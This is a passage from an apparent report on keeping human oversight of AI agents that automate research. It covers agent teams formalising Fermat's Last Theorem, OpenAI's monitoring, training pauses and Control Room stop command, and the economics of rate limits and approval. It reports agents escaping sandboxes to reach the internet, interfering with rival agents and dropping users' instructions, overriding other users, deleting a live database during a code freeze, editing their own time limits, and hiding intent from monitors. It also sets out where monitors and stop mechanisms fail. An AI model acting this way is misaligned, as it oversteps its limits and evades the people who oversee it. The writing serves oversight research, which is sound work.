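Counting defects is the most direct of these measures, but it also takes the most effort. A company would go back over old code and analyses, record which had turned out to be faulty, and sort them all by how closely people had reviewed them at the time. If 6% of lightly reviewed work had defects and only 2% of closely reviewed work did, the company would know roughly how much close review was reducing defects.

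Another proposal is to instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and see how often the overseers notice. This test measures what the overseers can catch, but not how attentive they are on an ordinary day or whether an AI system would try sabotage without being told to.

These measures are proposals. Chan and colleagues discuss what raises or lowers the demand for oversight but not how much oversight is enough, since companies, governments and the public would disagree about that. People could therefore use the measures to see that the gap was growing, yet disagree about how large it was.

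### Why experts could not settle their disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss how far the automation of AI research might go. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much sooner.

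Toner and colleagues traced the split to different views of how research works. In one, each improvement helps agents make the next, and progress accelerates until people are barely involved. In a more pessimistic version of this view, agents automate more and more of the work, but each advance needs so much more computing power that progress stalls. In a third, people keep discovering new kinds of work that agents cannot do yet, so people remain central however fast the field moves.

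The remaining picture follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If agents can do a share p of the work, and do it s times as fast as people, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If agents take over 80% of the work and do it 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't make it more than five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%.

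This is reassuring about the pace of progress, but it also suggests that human review could slow research considerably. If reviewing agents' work makes up half of that remaining 20%, a company that dropped review could nearly double its speed, from 4.8 times to 9.3 times. Competition pushed trading firms to buy faster equipment, and Toner and colleagues expect it to push AI companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects on oversight.

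Evidence may not settle the disagreement in time, because each side can explain away what the other regards as proof. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a basic limit and the other saw poor software that would soon be fixed. When agents automated another task, one side saw AI progress speeding up further progress, while the other thought agents were getting through the easy tasks and would get stuck on the harder ones.

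The order in which agents acquire skills adds to the problem. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, up to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warn that there may be little sign of progress there until shortly before full automation. People would then have very little time to decide whether to allow it.

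Participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and that governments and companies should prepare now. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on this subject probably take the possibility more seriously than most, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field. Their disagreement is more informative because it persisted among people who knew the subject well.

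### A thousand agents and one theorem

The best-documented work by a very large team of agents is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Other mathematicians had spent months checking it and had found a gap that took him a year to repair.

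A program can check a mathematical proof if somebody first translates it into a formal language such as Lean, where every step is explicit. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began doing this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 and expected it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model finished a complete formal version in 11 days. They wrote about 6 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) and 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard wrote in *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that the agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument rather than the more modern proof he was working on.

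Early attempts to have agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that split each statement into smaller ones and recorded which were still unproved. A researcher sometimes told them what to work on first, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

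*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which Anthropic used 1,000 agents, with no human direction once they had started. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They received 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 small results from the first run. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Each worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions later.

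The second run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first and produced a proof one-seventh as long. It was easier because the agents started with a list of milestones and some finished results.

A third of 6 billion is about 2 billion tokens. A token is roughly 0.75 English words, and an adult reads about 240 words a minute, so reading everything the agents wrote would take

2,000,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ÷ 60 ≈ 104,000 hours

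One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 52 years to read what the agents wrote. Keeping up as they worked would have taken about 3,600 people reading without a break. Each agent wrote about 870 words a minute on average, so even a reader assigned to a single agent would have fallen behind. The true reading time and number of readers needed are probably higher, because mathematical reasoning and code take much longer to read than ordinary English.

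Having people review the output would also have cost far more than producing it. The Next Web put the list price of the first run's 6 billion tokens at $300,000. At the same rate, the second run would cost about $100,000, and paying people $50 an hour to read its output would cost $5.2 million.

### Why nobody had to read it

Lean uses a fairly small program, its kernel, to check that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. The agents could try hundreds of bad ideas, misremember a theorem or argue in circles, and none of it would matter as long as the finished proof passed.

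People still had to make sure that the agents had proved the right statement. If somebody had accidentally written the theorem so that it applied only when n is a multiple of 4, the agents could have finished quickly, because Fermat proved that case. Lean would have accepted their correct proof of the wrong theorem. In the first run, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The statement is a single line about whole numbers, so a person can check it in a minute.

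Definitions need the same care when a theorem is about something more complicated than whole numbers. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the first proof with the papers it was based on, using one AI agent to make each comparison and another to challenge it. Some intermediate results covered only the special cases the proof needed, and others used different definitions from the papers, but Asher found no mathematical error as a result. These differences don't affect the final theorem, but they would matter to anyone who reused an intermediate result, assuming it meant the same as the published one.

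The proof checker also has to be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug, since patched, that let Lean accept a false proof of the theorem. Anthropic also had two independent programs check its first proof, so its result did not depend on Lean alone.

Before working on a statement, agents usually asked other agents whether it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and the second agent dropped its planned argument. These reviews saved effort, but the proof did not depend on them because Lean would have rejected a faulty step.

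### How much AI research a program can check

Parts of AI research resemble this. If an agent rewrites some training code to run faster, a program can time both versions and compare their outputs. Even so, a proof covers every possible case, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Other research depends more heavily on judgement:

| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
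|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code | It is faster and gives the same output on the tests | Whether the tests cover enough cases |
| Raise a benchmark score | The score went up | Whether the benchmark measures the right ability |
| Analyse an experiment | The numbers follow from the data | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Make a model safer | It fails fewer safety tests | Whether it behaves as well outside the tests |
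| Choose the next project | Whether it fits the budget | Whether it is worth doing |

An agent can raise a benchmark score without improving the ability people care about, and the program that calculates the score will still report success. Chan and colleagues think this could slow safety research in particular, because safety is harder to measure. If a model hides its bad behaviour, researchers may be unable to tell whether a new method has made it safer or only better at passing tests. Other AI research could then advance faster than the safeguards for it.

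Nobody has measured what share of AI research a program can check. Toner and colleagues note that existing tests of AI models contain far too few "messy" tasks, with vague goals or results that are hard to measure. Even if the share is large, people might still have too much left to review. If agents produced 20 times as much research as a company's staff used to, and a program could check 90% of it, the remaining 10% would still be twice the company's former output.

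The Next Web reports Buzzard as saying that the Fermat result taught mathematicians nothing about mathematics, although it showed a great deal about what AI can now formalise. The project also left out a step that research requires, choosing the question, because everyone already knew that the theorem was true and worth proving.

### Agents as judges of research

If programs cannot check the rest and people cannot read it, companies may ask agents to judge it. The evidence so far is discouraging. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Wang (2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

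With only 92 pairs, random guessing would match the best model's score about 4% of the time, so that score is weak evidence of skill. The task is also hard for people, who would disagree with the experts on almost a quarter of the pairs. The models' poor results are still striking because the newer models are much better at other work, which suggests that skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at choosing them.

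This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting benchmark scores. Models can practise that task on past examples because benchmark results show which of two ideas scored better, whereas even experts' answers about safety proposals are opinions.

Using several agents as reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% get past both, but if their blind spots are identical, 10% do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that copies of a model often make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a queue for computing jobs flooded it in the same way, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system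 accepted 117.

Groups of agents can also fail to use information that only some of them have. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong choice, and the facts that supported the right one were divided among them. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Human committees make the same mistake, but a company that divides its research among a thousand agents creates many more opportunities for it.

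Teams did much better when they could divide the work cleanly. In the same study, a team of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but they were told to search only the main parts of each project. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The lists had only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods would find more than using either alone.

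None of the games that teams of agents built together was fun or easy to play, whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or answered to a "CEO" agent. Agents running older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Agents running some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

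Research companies also have many employees, each with their own agents and different instructions. Anthropic tested an extreme case by telling three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to interfere with it. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or not at all. But in several of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents arranged a contest between the languages and the losers dropped their users' instructions, which no user had approved.

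*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem in tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In four simulated settings, groups of users did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget. In group orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped.

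These tests of teams took place in invented settings, except for the search for security flaws, which used real software. The 1,000 agents that later proved Fermat's Last Theorem coordinated well enough to finish, but they had a shared goal and a grader that checked each proof before accepting it. Agents doing research whose results are harder to measure would have to settle more of their disagreements by judgement.

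### Summaries, bans and ordinary review

People who cannot read the agents' work can read summaries of it. Lermen, a critic of this approach, argues that the summaries must compress more as agents produce more. In two hours, for example, a supervisor could read a 28,800-word report on the Fermat run, which is about one word for every 52,000 that the agents wrote. If the agents' output doubled and the supervisor's time did not, the ratio would be one to 104,000. At that scale, another agent will usually write the summary and decide what to leave out.

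Compression is harmless when the method can be trusted. Lean reduced the Fermat project to a single answer, that the proof was valid, and people could rely on it without losing anything important. An agent's summary of an experiment has no such guarantee. Supervisors can check parts of it against the original records, which works well for common faults. If 5% of experiments have a certain fault, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding it at least once, whether the agents ran a thousand experiments or a million. But if only one experiment in 100,000 has a dangerous fault, the same check has well under a 1% chance of finding it. Lermen's argument is therefore strongest for rare, serious problems, which are the ones supervisors most need to hear about.

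Davenport goes further and calls for a ban on large agent teams. A ban that covered every company would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. But it would need a good definition of "large", and the number of agents is a poor measure. Anthropic's first Fermat run used dozens of agents but produced three times as much text as the run with 1,000. A limit of 100 agents would have prohibited the run with 1,000 but allowed the first, which was harder to read. A limit on total output, or on what agents may do without approval, would address the concern more directly. Any such ban would also stop teams whose work a program can check completely.

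Lee replies that ordinary software review can scale, and there are good reasons to agree. No one at a large software company has read all of its code. Each team looks after its own part, automatic tests run on every change, and engineers read the changes closest to what they know. The 1,000 agents worked in a similar way. Each had its own copy of the code, and a grader checked its changes before they reached the shared version.

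But a software company's capacity for review grows as it hires engineers, because everyone who writes code can also read it. Adding a thousand agents adds no human reviewers. The company can have the agents review one another, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did, but the reviewers may share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code. Ordinary review also relies on most mistakes showing up as bugs that somebody can fix later. A misleading experiment may never cause a bug, but it may lead a company to train its next model in the wrong way.

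Companies could test Lee's claim with the defect count that Chan and colleagues propose. If agents' output grew tenfold and the share later found faulty fell to a tenth of its earlier level or less, review would be keeping the total number of faults from rising. The count would be most reliable for code, where faults tend to come to light, and least reliable for research conclusions that nobody checks again.

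## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and the return of human review

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. The company found out a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then had to bring people back into research that was already running, while its competitors continued theirs.

Much of that research was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a huge number of tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now controls this work more strictly than its finished products because training involves a great many actions that nobody looks at individually, taken by models that have not yet had all their safety training and checks. Researchers also use unusually large set-ups, including one in which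 10,000 agents worked on a famous mathematics problem.

### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to the July incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

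Staff therefore did not have to work out which jobs were dangerous before stopping them. They could stop the jobs first because training has no physical deadline. A Patriot crew that waits may be hit by a missile, but a training run can usually continue from a saved copy two weeks later.

The large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure computers, and OpenAI moved safety research first. That order makes sense because holding up all research equally would also delay the work that might make it safe to resume.

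OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not give a dollar figure. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release of Astra, its next major model, had slipped by some weeks.

### What monitoring costs

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and left out some jobs in which models used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. People review only the alerts that remain.

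OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing as running it, although this varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, monitoring the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would add about $20,000 to a $100,000 bill, whereas paying people to read everything the agents wrote would cost $5.2 million.

OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not reveal how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the total. If it monitored a quarter of the computing it uses to run models, monitoring would add 5% to that computing.

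Monitoring costs so little because people never see most of the output, so they also never see what the monitors miss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. According to The Next Web, earlier OpenAI research found that monitoring this reasoning could lead a model to hide its intent.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

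If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

| What staff know after 30 minutes | If work continues by default | Under OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is false | Continue | Continue |
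| The alarm is real | Pause | Pause |
| They cannot tell | Continue | Pause |

The rule changes the outcome only when staff can't tell whether anything is wrong, which is likely to happen often when agents work faster than people can follow. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so someone who wants to pause doesn't have to show that anything is wrong or take personal responsibility for interrupting an expensive run. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the faulty program kept trading while technicians tried to understand it.

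This default to stop will also halt some harmless work. Suppose the system raises 20 of these alarms a month, 18 of them false, and staff can clear 12 of the false ones in time. They will pause eight jobs, six of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasts a day, the company loses a total of six days of work on harmless jobs. It could reduce that loss by keeping better records or making its experiments easier to understand, so the rule gives it a practical reason to do both.

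A fast system can do a lot in thirty minutes. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring first detects something worrying, so a run might continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. An agent writing at the pace of the Fermat run, about 870 words a minute, would produce about 52,000 words in that hour. If staff need the full hour, the rule prevents only harm that takes longer than an hour to become irreversible, and an agent sending out confidential data could finish within minutes.

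The rule also depends on staff being able to stop a job once they decide to. A month after OpenAI announced the rule, stopping a job turned out to be difficult.

### Where the time went on 20 September

On 20 September an agent in training got past its restrictions. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes later and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that. But staff did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours after the alert.

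| Stage | Minutes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the incident to the alert | 12 | 7% |
| From the alert to a person's acknowledgement | 3 | 2% |
| From acknowledgement to the end of the run | 147 | 91% |

Noticing the problem took 15 minutes. The other three parts of the response, understanding the problem, deciding what to do and making the stop take effect, took 147 minutes. Instant detection would have shortened the run by only 15 minutes, whereas halving the last part would have shortened it by more than an hour.

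The delay reportedly happened because the run failed to stop automatically, so staff had to end it by hand. This explains why the run was still going when they acknowledged the alert, but not why they took over two more hours to end it. They may have assumed that the automatic halt had worked, or they may have tried to stop the run and found it hard. Somebody has to notice when an automatic halt fails, as Bainbridge warned about alarms.

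The 30-minute rule should have limited the damage. The alarm was real, so nobody could have shown it was false. If it was one of the highest-priority alerts, the rule required staff to pause the run two hours before they did. Either the system gave the alert a lower priority, or staff did not or could not follow the rule, and each possibility needs a different remedy.

The August measures had apparently helped OpenAI notice incidents sooner. It took a week to discover the July incident and 12 minutes to detect this one. The comparison covers only two incidents, which were different, so it doesn't show how reliable the monitoring is. But it suggests that the company had improved detection but still lacked a dependable way to act on an alert.

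### A stop command that works in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop command that the company announced in November. The system tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, testing and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job. Each job must repeatedly request model output from the company's servers. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay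 to zero.

The servers carry out the check, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop the program they wrote. This removes a common source of mistakes in a company where many people write their own experiments. At Knight, missing a single server was enough to cause the disaster.

The servers also refuse requests if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, so nobody can keep a job going by disabling it. OpenAI already applies this rule to all research on its most advanced models and is extending it to other research. An ordinary software fault could now interrupt all of the company's research on those models at once. If that happened often, researchers would have a strong motive to look for ways around Control Room.

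Two and a half hours is about 257 times as long as 35 seconds:

9,000 seconds ÷ 35 seconds ≈ 257

However, the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job, whereas the two and a half hours began with the alert and included the time staff took to decide. If staff took the full 30 minutes to decide and then used Control Room, the job would end 30 minutes and 35 seconds after the alert, about a fifth of the delay in September.

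To do better, the company has to let software make the first decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that its monitoring now stops a research job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. With a working automatic halt and the new stop command, the September run would have lasted less than 13 minutes after the incident began. Twelve of those minutes would have passed before the alert, so faster detection would then be the most useful improvement.

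If 10,000 agents each wrote 870 words a minute, they would still produce about 5 million words in the 35 seconds before they stopped, compared with 1.3 billion in two and a half hours. The command also cannot take back a message that an agent has already sent. OpenAI therefore still needs pre-set limits on what its agents can reach.

### The second pause

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, whereas the August measures had left some training running. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes OpenAI's conditions for resuming. The company had to confirm that it had fixed the weakness and do more testing in which people or models deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The pause lasted until 1 October, by which time OpenAI had added two independent safeguards, according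 to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

The pause gave people 11 days to review a problem that had developed in minutes. But it also delayed research on those models by 11 days, and pausing would become impractical if such incidents happened every month.

Kahn takes the second escape as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient. That is a fair judgement of the barriers meant to contain the models, but the monitoring worked better, since it raised the alarm quickly.

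A week after the incident, OpenAI proposed extending the burden of proof from single alarms to whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI. Reviewers would also need enough time and knowledge to reject a weak safety case, or the document could become a formality like the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed.

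OpenAI has also brought some human review back into its products. It says that if monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. If another company's software is using the model directly, the task stops. Users review only suspicious actions, which takes much less effort than approving every action. But monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and users who see many false alarms may start approving actions without reading them.

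### What rests on OpenAI's word

Nearly all the important figures come from OpenAI, including the September timings, the 20% monitoring overhead and the 35-second stop. News reports that repeat these figures do not independently confirm them.

Outsiders have examined part of the July incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate it, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. Their work does not establish why the September run took so long to stop or whether Control Room performs as described.

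OpenAI's account of September may also be incomplete. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have attempted another intrusion on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not answered questions about it. If Transluce is right, the 12-minute alert may not be typical of how the monitoring performed that weekend.

The two-and-a-half-hour delay is probably the most believable figure, since it makes the company that published it look bad. The 35-second figure makes OpenAI look good, so it deserves more caution, but an outside tester could easily check it. The tester could order a harmless job to stop without warning the staff, time the shutdown, and then switch off Control Room to see whether output had really stopped. Repeating the test at night and when the servers were busy would show whether the command works under difficult conditions.

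### Whether one company can pause alone

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow its example. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need a pause on its most capable models as long as the safeguards set out in its 186-page risk report held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that these safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic may be right, but it is judging its own safeguards and would lose time if it found them inadequate.

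In June, Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, however, it had withdrawn a pledge to pause by itself. It argued that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. These positions are consistent because, as in the payoff table for two trading firms, a company can want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing so alone.

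OpenAI's pauses show that an AI company can nevertheless stop some of its work on its own for a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over its hacking abilities. Unlike a trading firm, which gets nothing if it arrives a few microseconds late, an AI company can still sell a model it releases a few weeks late. A longer pause would hurt the company more, because customers and researchers would have more time to move elsewhere. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which may make long delays harder to defend. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure.

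OpenAI has called for common rules that would reduce this pressure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that companies act together and that governments change their incentives, help with monitoring and coordination, and encourage international cooperation. OpenAI promises specific proposals for pacing later. In a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies have also urged governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. Signing the letter requires little of them, since it does not commit any of them to stop at a particular point.

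A common rule could require companies to pause either for a fixed time or until they meet a safety standard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favours giving a company enough time to meet a standard. OpenAI's second pause worked roughly this way, because it was to last until the company had confirmed the fix and tested it further. A fixed delay might end before engineers had solved the problem, or hold up work that was already safe. But it is easier to enforce, because outsiders would only have to count days, not judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. If companies judged that for themselves, they would be under pressure to move as fast as the least cautious one.

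American politicians have concentrated on emergency stops. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

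Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and their developer may not control all of them. OpenAI can stop its research jobs centrally because they all depend on servers it controls. But an automatic stop failed even there in September, so California's regular checks may matter as much as the switch. The checks would be more useful if they also timed how long people take to decide to use the switch.

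## Design choices that keep human review possible

Keeping the ability to stop a system takes work even if nobody ever uses it. Engineers have to build the control, staff have to watch for trouble, and the system usually has to run more slowly so that staff can keep up. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to judge whether keeping such a choice open is worthwhile.

### What it is worth to be able to stop

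Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or later. Because development is permanent and an owner who waits can still build, waiting has an extra benefit if the owner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime. Ordinary calculations miss this benefit. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997) restates the result in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and stresses that it holds even for people who don't mind risk. According to the OECD, the benefit depends on an uncertain future, an action that people cannot undo, and a chance to learn more before taking it.

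A company choosing between two automated systems faces a similar decision. Suppose a full-speed system earns 100 in each of two periods, but nobody can stop it. A reviewable system earns only 90, because people take time to check its work, but they can stop it. In the second period there is a probability p of a fault that causes a loss of 300 instead of any earnings. If people stop the system, it earns nothing and loses nothing. The average totals are:

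full speed = 100 + (1 − p) × 100 − p × 300 = 200 − 400p

reviewable = 90 + (1 − p) × 90 = 180 − 90p

If p is 0.1, the full-speed system earns 160 and the reviewable one 171. They earn the same when p is about 0.065, and below that the full-speed system earns more.

When p is 0.1, being able to stop saves 30 on average, a tenth of the 300 loss. Running at the slower speed gives up 19, which leaves an advantage of 11. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that two common measures of option value differ, though Fisher treated them as equivalent. One measures the value of learning once the choice is open, which is 30 here. The other subtracts what is given up to keep the choice open, which gives 11. A designer who quoted only the 30 would overstate the case for review.

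The example assumes that people catch every fault in time and never stop a system that is working properly. If they caught fewer than about 63% of faults, the reviewable system would earn less than the full-speed one. Even if they caught every fault, the advantage would disappear if they stopped a properly working system more than about 14% of the time. If they never stopped anything, the reviewable system would earn 141, which is 19 less than the full-speed one.

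The example also leaves out who bears the loss. If the owner bears only 100 of the 300 loss and customers bear the rest, the owner can expect 180 from the full-speed system and will probably choose it, although the reviewable one is better for the owner and customers combined. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for land and other resources: private owners invest more than is best for society. Competitors could make the problem worse by taking customers from the slower system. Finally, nobody knows p for a new system, and an average is a poor guide if the loss would bankrupt the company or kill someone.

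### Limits on rate and quantity

Pre-set limits reduce the harm a system can do before anyone responds. A designer can work out a suitable rate from the response time:

highest rate = harm the owner can bear ÷ (harm per action × response time)

Suppose an agent issues refunds, each mistaken refund costs $100, and staff need two hours to respond at night. If the company can bear a loss of $12,000, the agent should issue at most 60 refunds an hour.

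The company also needs a ceiling on each refund, or a single payment of $50,000 could get through. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a fixed ceiling that applies however confident the agent is, because an agent can confidently misread a customer's request. The ceiling should be much lower for an agent that acts by itself than for one that drafts actions for a person to confirm. The hourly limit is still necessary, because a ceiling on each refund does not prevent thousands of small mistakes.

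Step limits hinder an agent less when it works efficiently. *CLASHarness (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, compared limits of 20 and 40 steps per task. People needed about 10 steps on average and never more than 18. Doubling the limit raised Claude Opus 5's pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points, because it rarely needed more than 20 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step limit in 89% of rounds. With 40 steps, its pass rate rose from 3% to 13%, but it spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands. The length of these tasks was known, whereas a research agent might need ten steps or ten thousand, so a tight limit could cut off good work.

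Software also has to enforce an agent's limits, because the agent can ignore instructions. *Bounded Loops (2026)* recounts how an agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but nothing in the software enforced it. An AI system can also try to change its own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, describes tests of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which runs experiments. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend its time limit. Designers therefore need to keep limits where the agent cannot edit them.

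### Approval in advance

Approval works best when the reviewer can see exactly what will happen. *Containing the Autonomous Operator (2026)* describes a design for agents that manage a company's servers. When an agent requests a restricted action, a gateway holds the request for a person to review. The reviewer sees the exact command, a preview of the changes, who asked for the action and why. The approval covers only that command and expires, so the agent cannot use it later for something else. Agents can read data and take most actions on test systems without approval, but a person must approve changes to the live system.

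Choosing the right actions for approval can keep the number of requests low. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted the actions of 536 software tools into five classes by how reversible they are, and built a guard that uses these classes to select actions for human approval. They tested it on 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 runs where they could link an attack to a particular action, the guard held that action for approval. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

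Catching all 29 attacks is a good result, but 29 is too few to show that the guard is reliable. A guard that missed one attack in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. The classes are also open to dispute. A reviewer working with AI approved 148 ratings, and only 75 matched Waghmare and Sufi's own.

Developers use user approval less than its prominence in safety advice might suggest. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, seven described requiring users to confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions. Fourteen used checks on whether the agent had completed its task correctly, and three used time limits. The developers said these controls limited what their agents could do and made them less flexible.

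### How agents wear down their overseers

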